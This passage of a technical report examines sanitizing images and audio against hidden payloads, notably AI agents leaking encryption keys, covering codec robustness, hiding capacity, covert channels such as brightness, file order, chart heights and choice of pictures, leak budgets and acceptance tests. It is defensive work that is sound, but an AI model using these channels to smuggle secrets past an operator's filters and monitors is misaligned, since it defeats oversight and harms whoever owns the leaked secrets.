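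| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.252 | 0.987 |
| TiCodec | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.826 |
| Heavy noise, then a denoiser | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.117 | 0.629 | 0.944 |
| HiFi-GAN vocoder | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.809 | 0.713 | 0.995 |
| Vocos vocoder | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

A vocoder is a network that generates a waveform from a simplified spectrogram that leaves out the phases. Anything hidden only in the phases would be lost, but two of the older watermarks in the table, Timbre and AWARE, scored above 0.7 after both vocoders.

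CRAW shows directly what an adaptive sender can achieve, because it started as a copy of the Timbre mark. On a subset of 200 recordings, the copy scored 0.077 after EnCodec. Training on a wider range of distortions raised this to 0.994 but made the sound noticeably worse. The researchers restored most of the quality by letting the decoder focus on the most useful moments of a recording and by removing the mark from the most audible tenth of the spectrogram. They also repeated each of the ten message bits three times, which worked better against codecs than either of two more sophisticated error-correcting codes. The finished version scored 0.982.

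In *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a longer message of 32 bits, hidden in speech clips of up to 2.5 seconds from the large Emilia collection. They trained three versions with increasing emphasis on EnCodec. The table includes PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate speech. Unprocessed speech scored 4.64 in their tests.

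| Training | Bits correct after EnCodec | Estimated capacity | PESQ before EnCodec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 78.8% | 8 bits | 3.73 |
| Focused on EnCodec | 95.6% | 24 bits | 3.51 |
| Heavily focused on EnCodec | 97.1% | 26 bits | 3.43 |

The gain disappeared when Hu and colleagues converted the audio to 16,000 samples a second before running EnCodec, and bit accuracy was close to guessing for all three versions. The loss of high frequencies alone can't explain this, because the version focused on EnCodec kept more than 98% of its bits after ordinary resampling. The two steps together may do more damage than either does alone. Or the program may have fed the 16,000-sample audio into a model built for 24,000 samples a second, which would have processed the speech as if it were playing at 1.5 times its normal speed.

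Marks that withstood EnCodec also failed against other codecs. TiCodec reduced DeltaMark's detection rate to 6.9%. WavTokenizer, which describes speech with a single codebook, left NeuMark's more robust version with 54% of its bits correct and a detection score of 0.50. These codecs look promising for a sanitizer, but neither mark was trained on them. CRAW was not trained on TiCodec either, yet its score of 0.826 corresponds to finding about 71% of the marks.

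### Changing the playing speed

Wu and colleagues also played the recordings at 0.8 to 1.2 times normal speed. All seven marks they compared had kept at least 99% of their bits without processing, but all were harder to recover after the speed change.

| Mark | Bits correct after speed change |
| --- | --- |
| Timbre | 49% |
| WavMark | 51% |
| AudioSeal | 52% |
| TraceableSpeech | 55% |
| VoiceMark | 62% |
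| NeuMark, two versions | 76% and 82% |

Playing a recording 10% faster shortens it and raises every frequency by 10%, so a 1,000 Hz component of the mark moves to 1,100 Hz. A decoder that reads the pattern at fixed frequencies then reads the wrong ones. Changing the duration but not the pitch has much less effect. When Chernin and Fetaya slowed speech by 20% in this way, all six marks still scored at least 0.888.

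A speed change, like a small shift of an image, mostly moves the payload and does not necessarily destroy it. A receiver could try 81 speeds from 0.8 to 1.2, in steps of 0.005, and use a known 16-bit pattern to identify the right one. The pattern would appear by chance in about one search in 800. Wu and colleagues did not test such a search, so their figures apply only to receivers that don't correct the speed.

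The change is also easy to hear. At 1.2 times normal speed, the pitch rises by more than three semitones, enough to put a song in a different key. The test combines a wide range of speeds, so it doesn't show how well marks would survive a change too small to notice.

### What happens to the sound

Listening tests give the best evidence of quality. In a MUSHRA test, listeners compare several versions of a recording with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. *Switchcodec* (2026) reports one with 20 experienced listeners, five speech clips and five music clips.

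| Codec | About 2.67 kbps | About 5.33 kbps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EnCodec | 61.3 | 70.4 |
| DAC | 86.3 | 88.9 |

*Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (2025) counts scores of 50 to 75 as medium quality and anything above 75 as high. On that scale, EnCodec is medium and DAC is high. The designers of a rival codec ran the test on only ten clips, but *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) also describes DAC as better than EnCodec in listening tests on speech, music and environmental sounds.

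Codecs that sound better can also leave more payloads detectable. In the tests by Brulec and colleagues, the detector found DeltaMark in 96.5% to 99.5% of clips after DAC, depending on the number of codebooks, and AudioSeal in 55.2% to 91.0%. EnCodec at 3 kbps removed more but still left DeltaMark detectable in more than half the clips, and listeners gave EnCodec only 61 points at a similar bitrate.

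Neural codecs clearly lower the automatic quality scores of speech. Hu and colleagues passed clean speech through EnCodec and measured a drop in PESQ from 4.64 to 3.63. With HiFiCodec, the score fell to between 2.5 and 2.6. Part of the loss may come from the encoder and decoder networks, since Brulec and colleagues measured a PESQ of only 3.89 when they skipped the codebooks.

The sender also loses audio quality. DeltaMark had a PESQ of 3.32 before any cleaning, compared with 4.48 for AudioSeal, so a suspicious listener might notice the difference. But if a gateway runs every file through a neural codec, all recordings will sound slightly synthetic. The sender can also avoid much of the loss with a method like CRAW, which had a PESQ of 3.99.

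Music is harder to assess, because the studies of DeltaMark, NeuMark, CRAW and the 32-bit payload all used speech. The 24 kHz version of EnCodec dulls cymbals and other bright sounds because it removes everything above 12 kHz, half its sampling rate. *Audio Pirates* (2026) reports that on music and environmental sounds, MP3 kept listening scores above 94 but left most watermarks in place, while EnCodec preserved the quality and removed three of five watermarks, though not AudioSeal. Apart from the DM-SUDS test on city noises, there is little evidence on how such cleaning affects secret payloads in sounds other than speech.

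These studies also don't measure whether a cleaned voice still sounds like the same person. Wu and colleagues describe neural codecs as preserving the speaker's identity, but they measured only general quality, intelligibility and waveform error. A codec could produce clear, pleasant speech in a slightly different voice. Speaker-verification software could check for this. Kreuk and colleagues used it on the hidden sentences they recovered, and its decisions about whether two voices belonged to the same person were correct in 82% of cases, compared with 85% for the original recordings. An operator who cleans voice messages could run the same test on the carriers before and after cleaning.

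## How many hidden bits can remain at a given output quality

The closer a cleaned file stays to the original, the more of a payload can survive. Information theory can quantify this trade-off without assuming a particular hiding scheme or decoder.

### A game between sender and sanitizer

Moulin and O'Sullivan's *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* treats hiding as a game between a sender and an attacker, here the sanitizer. The sender may change the carrier by a limited amount, and the attacker may then change the result by another limited amount. The hiding capacity is the highest rate at which messages still arrive reliably when both sides play as well as they can.

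Cohen and Lapidoth (2002), in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, solve the game for carriers whose samples are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Distortion is limited to a mean squared error of P for the sender and N for the sanitizer. The sender moves first. The sanitizer may know the hiding scheme but not the secret key, and the receiver has the key but doesn't know what the sanitizer will do.

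If the sanitizer can only add noise that does not depend on the file, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per sample.

This is the standard capacity formula for a signal of power P sent through Gaussian noise of power N. It applies when the receiver has the original picture, because the receiver can subtract it and keep only the payload and the noise. The capacity is the same even when the receiver doesn't have the original. Costa had already proved this for Gaussian noise in a model called "writing on dirty paper", in which the writer can see the dirt beforehand but the reader can't tell it from the ink.

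The sender can fit the payload to the picture so that the receiver can read it without the original. Suppose a pixel has the value 183. To send a 0, the sender moves it to the nearest multiple of 20, which is 180. To send a 1, the sender moves it to the nearest value halfway between two multiples, which is 190. If noise then turns 190 into 187, the receiver still reads a 1, because 187 is closer to 190 than to 180.

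Costa's method does this for many samples together. Let u be the picture, w the sender's change and z the noise. The sender chooses a codeword v = w + αu, with α = P/(P + N), and the receiver gets u + w + z. Then

v − α(u + w + z) = w − α(w + z).

The picture u cancels out, so it adds nothing to the receiver's uncertainty about v.

### A picture of 512 by 512 pixels

The grey picture from the section on regeneration has 262,144 pixels. If the payload is at a PSNR of 40 dB and the noise is at 30 dB, or about 8 grey levels, their mean squared errors are 6.5 and 65. P/N is then 0.1, and the capacity is ½ log₂ 1.1, or about 0.069 bit per pixel. The whole picture can carry about 18,000 bits, enough for seventy 256-bit encryption keys.

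The table gives the capacity for the same payload at other noise levels.

| PSNR of the added noise | Bits per pixel | Bits per picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 dB | 0.50 | 131,000 |
| 35 dB | 0.20 | 52,000 |
| 30 dB | 0.069 | 18,000 |
| 25 dB | 0.022 | 5,900 |
| 20 dB | 0.0072 | 1,900 |

The capacity depends only on the ratio of the error the sender introduces to the error the sanitizer adds. A sender who accepts a PSNR of 35 dB instead of 40 can get 52,000 bits through noise at a PSNR of 30 dB. When the noise is much stronger than the payload, another 10 dB of noise cuts the capacity to about a tenth. To leave room for less than one key, the sanitizer would have to add noise of about 69 levels (a PSNR of 11 dB), which would ruin the picture.

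The formula requires both limits to hold for every file. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the capacity is zero if the limits only have to hold on average, but most payloads can still survive. For example, if the pixel values of photographs have a standard deviation of 50 levels, a sanitizer with an average error limit of 65 could replace about 2.6% of the photographs with flat grey and leave the rest untouched. No code for a single file can then be fully reliable, so the capacity is zero by definition. Yet about 97% of the payloads would arrive undamaged, and a sender could make up for the losses by sending the message twice.

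### Why working schemes carry much less

Published watermarks carry far fewer bits than the formula allows. *SpecGuard* (2025) reports tests with messages of 64, 128 and 256 bits. At 128 bits, the marked pictures had a PSNR of 42.9 dB, and the decoder got 99% of the bits right. At the same PSNR, the formula allows about 9,500 bits in the example picture after noise at 30 dB.

One reason is that the proof relies on codes nobody could use, because the sender and receiver would have to search a random list of at least 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries. Practical codes need more structure, which reduces their capacity somewhat.

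Simple receivers also treat the picture itself as noise. For this case, Ramkumar and Akansu (1998) use a formula that adds the picture's variance to N. With a standard deviation of 50 levels, the example picture would carry only about 480 bits. Receivers can do better by concentrating on the parts of the picture that interfere least, but the difference between 480 and 18,000 bits gives an idea of how much a sender can gain from Costa's approach.

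Watermark designers also give up some capacity so that the mark survives other kinds of processing. According to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a longer message tends to reduce picture quality, raise the bit error rate or make the mark less robust. SpecGuard's decoder still got 82% of the bits right after a 45-degree rotation. The formula does not account for rotation, and a code designed only for added noise would probably fail completely on a rotated image.

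Real pictures are also worse carriers than the theory assumes. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that, for a given variance, independent Gaussian samples are the easiest carrier to hide data in. A drawing with equal numbers of pure black and pure white pixels is at the other extreme. A sanitizer can remove all small changes to it by setting every pixel to black or white, whichever is nearer. To survive this, a change must move a pixel by at least half the range from black to white. At a PSNR of 40 dB, the sender can change only about 105 of the 262,144 pixels by that much. The choice of which pixels to change conveys at most 1,300 bits, even if the receiver has the original.

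Photographs fall between these extremes, and their calculated capacity depends on the model used. *A framework for evaluating the data-hiding capacity of image sources* computes capacities for three statistical models of images, and *The Edge Process Model and Its Application to Information-Hiding Capacity Analysis* (Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues, 2006) proposes another that accounts for edges. A sanitizer's designer who knows only the noise level therefore can't rule out 18,000 hidden bits, though a sender may not achieve that many.

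### Denoising and regeneration

Cohen and Lapidoth's best attack adds noise and also pulls every value towards the average, which weakens the payload as well as the picture. The strength of the pull depends on how much the values in the file vary, which the sanitizer can measure without knowing anything about the hiding scheme.

The next table gives the capacity of 262,144 independent Gaussian values under each of the two attacks, at the same limits as before, 40 dB for the sender and 30 dB for the sanitizer.

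| Standard deviation of the values | Added noise only | Best attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 levels | 18,000 bits | 17,600 bits |
| 20 levels | 18,000 bits | 15,300 bits |
| 10 levels | 18,000 bits | 7,900 bits |
| 5.5 levels or less | 18,000 bits | 0 bits |

In the last row, the values vary so little that the sanitizer can replace them all with their average and stay within its limit. Smooth sky or a blank wall in a photograph might come close to this.

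The best attack is mathematically the same as adding stronger noise and then removing it as well as possible. For a standard deviation of 10 levels, the sanitizer adds noise of about 12 levels and then moves each value a little more than halfway back to the average. The remaining error in the picture is 8 levels, exactly the limit, but the payload has gone through noise of about 12.

As with the removal theorem, the receiver can't recover the lost information by processing the file again. Cohen and Lapidoth's upper limit holds even if the receiver knows exactly what the sanitizer did. Denoising improves the picture by using knowledge of what pictures look like, which doesn't help recover a random payload because the payload is independent of that knowledge.

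Regeneration with a diffusion model uses the same two steps with a much better denoiser. In the Gaussian game, each pixel is independent of its neighbours, so the denoiser can only pull each value towards the average. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are closely related, and a trained model has learned patterns of edges and textures that help it remove noise. If a model can restore a picture from noise at 20 dB to a final quality of 30 dB, at most 1,900 bits of a 40 dB payload survive, compared with 18,000 if plain noise alone is used to reach 30 dB. The model may also discard part of the payload when it rebuilds the picture.

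PSNR also understates how much a sanitizer can change a picture while keeping it acceptable. SpecGuard's rotated pictures had a PSNR of about 12 dB, although a rotated photograph shows the same scene. A regenerated picture with slightly shifted leaves or gravel also scores badly on squared error, but few viewers would object. An operator who judges quality by eye therefore allows larger changes than the 30 dB limit in the example does.

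None of this protects against payloads in a generator's starting noise, since they aren't small changes to an existing picture. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* analyses a simplified version of that case. Each output value is the sum of a part fixed by the prompt, a part U that comes from the starting noise, and fresh randomness Z that the sender can't control. The sanitizer regenerates the file with the same generator, L times in a row. The capacity per value is then

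C = ½ log₂ [σ² / (σ² − β²ᴸ σ_U² (1 − 2⁻²ᴿ))],

where σ² = σ_U² + σ_Z², β is the factor by which each pass weakens the payload, and R is the number of secret key bits per value. In the paper's example, σ_U² is 4, σ_Z² is 1 and R is 2. The gentlest possible regeneration has β² = 0.8.

| Passes | Capacity per value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 bit |
| 1 | 0.66 bit |
| 5 | 0.20 bit |
| 10 | 0.06 bit |

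The capacity approaches zero but never reaches it. If all 16,384 starting values of Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved this way, about 1,000 bits would survive ten passes. By then, the squared error in the detail that the prompt doesn't determine would be about two-thirds of the squared error between two unrelated pictures generated from the same prompt. Real generators are more complicated, so the example shows how capacity declines but doesn't predict how many bits would survive in a particular system.

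### Payloads in what the file shows

A sender can also put the payload in the content that a sanitizer is supposed to preserve. Average brightness is the simplest example. Noise at 30 dB changes each pixel by about 8 levels but changes the average of all 262,144 pixels by only about 0.016 level. According to Metere, a sender can transmit about 8 bits per picture by making each picture in a series slightly lighter or darker.

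Giving every picture the same average brightness would close this channel, but it would make dark and bright charts equally grey. Metere's filter instead shifts each picture to the nearest of eight allowed averages, which limits the channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per picture. Metere describes this as an upper bound, and a sender who uses only one bit per picture still gets every bit through. If the allowed averages are evenly spaced, the shift can be as large as 16 brightness levels, which a viewer may notice. Allowing only two averages would reduce the limit to 1 bit per picture but could require a shift of 64 levels.

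The 3-bit limit applies only to the picture's average brightness. A sender can also make the left half lighter than the right, and shifting the brightness of the whole picture doesn't change that difference. Each additional region adds capacity, so a picture can leak more than 3 bits in total.

The order of N distinguishable files can carry log₂(N!) bits, so the order of 58 pictures is enough for a 256-bit key. Metere's remedy is to send the files in the order of their hashes, which are fixed-length numbers computed from each file's contents. The receiver then gets the same order whatever order the sender chose.

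Metere argues that a sender could get around this only by finding a second file with the same hash as an existing one, which is practically impossible. This seems too optimistic, because any small change to a file also changes its hash, so a sender who controls the contents has some influence over the sorted order. The operator can avoid the problem by shuffling the files at random, or by including in the hash a secret that the sender doesn't know. Neither works for the pages of a report or the slides of a talk, whose order matters. Metere exempts such sequences if a trusted program has signed them.

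Data played as audible tones is harder to remove. A tune that uses eight different notes at four notes a second carries 12 bits a second, so a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds. MP3 compression and neural codecs preserve the notes because listeners would notice if they changed. Metere's audio filter stopped the audible-tone encoders he tried, but he doesn't claim that it works in general, and he calls the problem an arms race. Images can also carry data in plain view. A 64 by 64 grid of black and white squares holds 4,096 bits, and any cleaning that leaves ordinary print legible would leave the squares legible too.

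No filter can reliably tell such files from real media, so Metere relies on digital signatures. When the system starts, the operator lists the trusted signing keys and the kinds of media the agent may send, such as synthesized speech or charts. A file passes unaltered if it has a valid signature for its exact contents and belongs to a permitted kind. The filter cleans everything else, and a stricter operator can block unsigned audio.

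The signature proves which program made the file, but not that the content is free of hidden data. A trusted chart program will sign a chart of whatever numbers the agent supplies. If a chart has twelve bars and a reader can tell 100 different heights apart, the heights can carry almost 80 bits, so four charts would be enough for a key. A sanitizer can't change the heights without making the chart wrong, so the operator would have to compare the chart with the data it is supposed to show.

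An agent can also hide bits in its choice of subject, which leaves even less to check. If it illustrates its messages with pictures from a library of 1,024, each choice can convey 10 bits, and 26 pictures can convey a key. Regenerating the pictures does not remove these bits, because a good regeneration shows the same subject. Metere's tests include word choice in text but not the choice of what a picture shows. An operator can restrict this channel by having a separate program choose the illustrations, or by not allowing any.

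### Small leaks add up

At 3 bits per picture, a 256-bit key needs 86 pictures and a four-digit PIN needs five. The table gives the number of pictures for several of the channels above.

| Channel | Bits per picture | Pictures for a 256-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average brightness, two levels | 1 | 256 |
| Average brightness, eight levels | 3 | 86 |
| Choice among 1,024 subjects | 10 | 26 |
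| Twelve-bar chart | 80 | 4 |

The limit on the number of files has to be lower than this, because an attacker can guess missing bits. After 84 pictures at 3 bits each, only 4 bits of the key are unknown, which leaves 16 possibilities. After 42 pictures, 130 bits are still unknown, too many to guess. If brightness were the only channel, 42 pictures per key would be a sensible limit.

A sender can also make a pixel payload less conspicuous by spreading it across more files. *Game-theoretic Analysis to Content-adaptive Reversible Watermarking* (2019) mentions earlier work by Ker on batch steganography, in which the sender decides how to divide a payload among many carriers. By the Gaussian formula, one picture with a payload at 40 dB can carry 18,000 bits after noise at 30 dB. After the same noise, ten pictures with payloads at 50 dB can carry slightly more in total, although each payload adds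 only a tenth as much squared error to its picture.

Sanitizing reduces the number of hidden bits each file can carry, and a limit on files determines how quickly those bits accumulate. A limit of 42 pictures would be useless without sanitizing, because a single picture could carry many keys in its lowest bits. Sanitizing also needs a limit, because even 1 bit per picture eventually adds up to a key. For audio, the limit should apply to minutes of sound as well as the number of files, since one long recording can carry as much as many short ones.

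Metere combines the two by giving each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. The system deducts the bits that each suspicious message might carry, and delays or blocks further messages when the allowance runs out. For example, with an allowance of 60 bits that refills by 10 bits a day, an agent could send 20 pictures at 3 bits each immediately and then about ten every three days. Leaking 126 bits through brightness would take almost a week, so replacing the key every few days would keep the leak below 126 bits.

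Counting hidden bits separately for each destination understates how much one attacker can collect by watching several of them. Ten destinations allowed 60 bits each can together receive 600 bits, more than two full keys. The operator therefore also needs a total for everything the agent sends, and for all agents with access to the same secret.

Some services can't work within such limits. An agent that produces 1,000 charts a day could leak 3,000 bits a day just by giving each chart one of eight brightness levels, even if the sanitizer destroyed every payload in the pixels. It is safer to keep long-lived keys where that agent cannot read them.

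## Choosing, ordering and testing the steps in practice

Before choosing a filter, the operator should decide how much may leak and how much quality the files may lose. For outgoing files, the leak limit depends on the secret. For a 256-bit key, the 126 bits from the previous section are a reasonable limit on the total leak while the key is in use. If an agent sends 20 pictures a day and the operator replaces the key once a week, this allows 0.9 bit per picture. Metere's filter leaves up to 3 bits per picture in the average brightness alone, so it can't meet the limit however well it cleans the pixels. Replacing the key every two days would reduce the brightness leak to at most 120 bits per key.

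For incoming files, the limit is the smallest payload worth stopping, which may be only a 50-byte web address for downloading a malicious program.

The limit on quality loss should depend on how people use the file. A holiday photograph can lose some texture in the grass, but every digit on an invoice has to stay the same.

### Doing without the picture

The safest way to send a picture is to have a trusted program draw it instead of the agent. For example, an agent sending a chart of twelve monthly sales figures can pass the figures to a program that always draws charts in the same size, colours and font. The pixels then depend only on the figures, so a pixel filter has nothing to remove. The figures can still carry about 80 bits, as the previous section calculated. If the program instead fetches the figures from the sales database itself, the agent chooses only which chart to draw, and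 a choice among 32 charts conveys 5 bits.

The operator can send speech as text for the recipient's device to read aloud. A minute of speech takes about 15 million bits as 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples a second, but its 150 or so words take about 7,000 bits as text. Text is also easier for the operator to check.

However, someone has to write and maintain a program for each kind of chart. Photographs cannot be redrawn from data, so they still need a sanitizer.

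### The order of the steps

1. Compute a hash of the original file, check any signatures, and run a payload detector. Later steps would erase the evidence.
2. Decode the file and write a new one from its pixels or samples alone.
3. Apply cheap transforms that suit the content.
4. Regenerate the file only if the risk justifies the cost and nobody depends on its fine detail.
5. Save the file once in its final format and add a new provenance record.
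6. Deduct the bits the file might still carry from the sender's allowance, then release the file or hold it back.
7. Log the hashes, the software version, the checks and the decision.

The decoder should run in an isolated process, because a malformed image can exploit a bug in it. The program should apply the orientation and colour profile stored in the metadata before discarding it, or some pictures will appear sideways or in the wrong colours. It should also flatten transparent areas onto a plain background, because a fully transparent pixel still stores three colour values, where a sender can put anything unseen.

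For photographs, resizing and JPEG compression are a sensible pair, since some payloads survive one but not the other. JPEG compression at quality 70 stopped all decoding of Pulsar images, by Frants and Agaian's criterion. When they shrank the images from 256 to 224 pixels and enlarged them again, decoding failed in only 59% of cases. Resizing also altered the images more, with a score of 0.065 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, five times that of JPEG compression. Resizing worked much better against the hiding networks that Sun and colleagues tested.

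Charts and screenshots have sharp edges that JPEG blurs, so rounding the pixel values, adding noise and saving in a lossless format suits them better. The noise should be added after the rounding. Otherwise, a sender who knows the rounding levels can place every value in the middle of its step, and the rounding will remove nearly all the noise. With 64 levels and noise with a standard deviation of 1, such a value has only about a 4% chance of landing on a different level.

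Regeneration should follow any reduction in size, because halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels to process. Frants and Agaian suggest reserving their method for higher-risk entry points. Pictures from unknown senders are an obvious candidate, provided nobody needs to read small print in them.

The operator also has to decide what happens when a step fails. Metere's system blocks a message if an active step crashes, except that it lets outgoing text through if the language model that rephrases it is unavailable. An image sanitizer should not copy this exception, because an attacker who can overload the model could then switch off the cleaning.

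### Time for 10,000 pictures a day

The table compares JPEG compression with Frants and Agaian's adversarial method (ADS) and Robinette and colleagues' diffusion sanitizer (DM-SUDS). The last column assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

| Method | Size tested | Time per picture | 10,000 pictures | 10,000 one-megapixel pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | 256 × 256 | 1.7 to 1.8 ms | 17 to 18 seconds | 4 to 5 minutes |
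| ADS | 256 × 256 | 83 ms | 14 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| DM-SUDS | 128 × 128 | 1.6 to 2.2 s | 4.5 to 6 hours | 11 to 16 days |

Frants and Agaian used an RTX 5080 graphics card, while the DM-SUDS times come from a different computer, so the times are only roughly comparable. Processing several pictures together could also reduce the diffusion methods' time per picture.

At full size, DM-SUDS would need more than ten such computers to keep up with 10,000 pictures a day. If the operator regenerated only the riskiest 2%, one computer could finish in 5 to 8 hours. Each picture would still take about two minutes, which is acceptable for email but too slow for chat.

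### Provenance marks lost in cleaning

AI companies increasingly mark generated files so others can recognise them. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Google uses the SynthID watermark, OpenAI supports C2PA, and Meta uses watermarks and C2PA labels. C2PA is an industry standard for signed metadata that records where a file came from and how it was edited.

Rebuilding a file removes its C2PA record. Copying the old record into the new file doesn't help, because its signature covers a hash of the original contents, which won't match the new file. Watermarks may survive light cleaning, but regeneration erases many of them. Without the record or a watermark, the recipient may mistake a generated picture for a photograph.

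The operator can limit this loss by signing the cleaned file. The program checks the old record before cleaning, then attaches a new one that lists the original signer, whether the file was AI-generated, and the fact that it was cleaned. It should write these facts in a fixed format instead of copying the old record, whose free text and preview images could carry a payload. The recipient has to trust the operator to have reported the old record accurately, since the original signature is gone.

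The operator usually can't restore another company's watermark after cleaning, but can check for one beforehand and record the result. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, signatories to the EU's code of practice on marking AI content promise free detection tools. They also have until 2 February 2027 to provide a common way of finding the right detector for a file. For confidential pictures, the operator needs a detector that runs locally, because uploading them to an online service would leak them.

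### Who has to keep the marks

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. A provider is a company or public body that develops such a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026).

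Deployers, organisations that use AI systems professionally, must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. Companies that only pass on other people's files have neither duty. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list hosting services, online platforms and broadcasters as examples of such companies, and strongly encourage them to preserve marks. A company that cleans incoming email with ordinary compression seems to be one of these companies.

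A gateway that regenerates pictures is a less certain case, because a company that puts its own AI system into service can count as a provider. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes an exception for AI systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. Very light regeneration probably qualifies, but a model that redraws faces or lettering might not, so the operator should get legal advice before installing one.

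A provider that cleans its own system's output should add the mark after cleaning. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports that the final guidelines exempt output at intermediate stages of a closed production process, but not the finished file. Losing a mark between two internal steps therefore matters little if the file has one when it leaves that process.

The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show compliance with Article 50. Signatories use both signed metadata and a watermark. They also agree to keep existing metadata marks, as far as technically feasible, when their AI systems transform a file. A signatory that runs a regenerating sanitizer would have to take that commitment into account.

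The code can also affect companies that have not signed it. According to Slaughter and May, providers that sign must have acceptable use policies that forbid removing marks. A customer that cleans pictures from such a provider could therefore break its contract without breaking the AI Act. Whether security cleaning counts as removal depends on the policy's wording, and a large customer may be able to negotiate an exception.

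California's AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025 by AB 853, requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to mark their output. From 1 January 2027, it also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data or signatures, to the extent technically feasible. The ban covers social networks, search engines, and file-sharing and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. A company that cleans only its own email is not such a platform, but a large file-sharing service that sanitizes every upload would have to preserve the data.

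### Exempting signed files

Instead of signing files after cleaning, the operator can use Metere's exemption for signed files, which preserves their quality and their marks.

An attacker who takes over the trusted program can have anything signed until someone restarts it. Metere gives each program a new key whenever it starts and keeps the key outside the program's memory. This makes the key hard to steal, but the attacker can request signatures through the program without stealing it. Metere also records who launched the program, which helps an investigation but doesn't stop the leak.

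A single picture exempted from cleaning can leak thousands of encryption keys through its lowest bits. Cleaning files and then signing them is therefore the better default, and the operator should reserve exemptions for files that cleaning would spoil. Restarting the trusted programs every day shortens an attack if the attacker can't break in again.

A valid C2PA signature is not a good reason to exempt a file from these steps. The signature identifies the signer and shows that nobody has altered the file since signing, but the signer may have hidden a payload in it beforehand.

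### Files that should stay as they are

Doctors, courts and accountants may rely on details that a generative model would invent. In a medical scan, the model could remove a small lesion or add one, and the doctor couldn't tell. Simple rounding can also do harm. Many scanners record 4,096 or more shades of grey so that doctors can bring out faint differences, and rounding to 64 levels would merge many of those shades.

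Since a lossless rewrite leaves any payload in the pixels intact, the operator has to control where the file can go. A hospital can keep scans on a closed network, accept only those its own scanners have signed, and display them on computers that can't run programs extracted from images.

Evidence shouldn't go through even a lossless rewrite, because the new file has a different hash and a court may question whether it is the same recording. The operator should seal the original and give investigators a cleaned copy, clearly labelled as such. Staff can work with text extracted from scanned contracts and invoices, but the operator should keep the originals so that someone can check disputed figures against them.

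Speech used to identify a person should not go through a neural codec, which may change the voice slightly. The identification software can instead process the original recording on an isolated computer that returns only a score.

### An acceptance test

The operator should test the complete sanitizer, including the final save, on the kinds of files it will handle. Frants and Agaian made all 64 of their test pictures with a single fixed key and a model trained on photographs of churches, so their results may not apply to portraits or screenshots.

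The test should include payloads in low-order bits, JPEG coefficients, learned patterns and a generator's noise. For audio, it should include ultrasound, echoes and patterns trained to survive neural codecs. Metere recommends adding schemes that suit the organisation's own field. The testers should keep at least one scheme secret from the designers, who might otherwise tune the sanitizer to the test.

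For each scheme, the testers hide fresh random messages with and without error correction, clean the files and try to decode the messages. They then retrain the decoder on one set of cleaned files and test it on another. To simulate a sender who knows the sanitizer, they also retrain the encoder, with the sanitizer or a close imitation placed between the encoder and the decoder.

Two controls help to interpret the results. First, the decoder should recover nearly everything from uncleaned files, because otherwise its failure on cleaned files proves little. Second, the testers should compare the decoded bits with messages from other, randomly chosen files. Any apparent leak in this comparison comes from chance or from the decoder's tendency to produce certain outputs.

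The more files an attacker can send, the more trials the test needs. If no complete message gets through in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent allowed to send 42 pictures would have a 34% chance of getting at least one message out. If none gets through in 3,000 attempts, the upper limit on that chance falls to about 4%.

Each type of content needs its own quality check.

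| Content | Check before and after cleaning |
| --- | --- |
| Photographs | People compare the pictures without knowing which is the original |
| Faces | Face-recognition software still matches the person |
| Documents and screenshots | Text recognition gives exactly the same characters |
| Charts | The values read from the chart match the data |
| Speech | The transcripts agree, and speaker verification gives the same answer |
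| Music | Listeners rate both versions |

Several results should stop a sanitizer from going into use:

- The retrained decoder does clearly better than the original one, so the sanitizer has moved the payload without destroying it.
- The average error rate is close to 0.5, but a few files decode perfectly.
- Some files decode with error rates far above 0.5, so the receiver could flip the bits.
- Files of a certain size or format come out unchanged.
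- Cleaning a file a second time changes nothing, so a sender could prepare a stable picture in advance.
- The PSNR is high, but a digit or a name has changed.

The operator should repeat the test after every change to the sanitizer, and watch the logs for an agent that sends many versions of the same picture.

### A screenshot

Suppose an agent wants to send a software supplier a 1,280 by 800 pixel screenshot of an error message. Its lowest bits alone could hold 12,000 encryption keys of 256 bits each. The agent has access to one such key, and the operator has set the limit at 126 bits.

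The program hashes the file, finds no trusted signature and rebuilds the picture. It then runs text recognition and passes the text to the password scanner, since a pixel filter would not remove a password shown on the screen. The agent can also hide almost 17 bits of data in the window's position, because a window of 880 by 500 pixels fits on this screen in about 120,000 places. The program therefore crops the picture to the window.

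Rounding every pixel to the few colours the interface uses removes most faint payloads. But letters have soft edges, so the allowed colours must include intermediate shades. If the window shows 2,000 characters and the agent can switch one edge pixel in each between two allowed colours, it can still send 2,000 bits, or almost eight 256-bit keys. Stronger noise or compression might stop this but would also blur the text.

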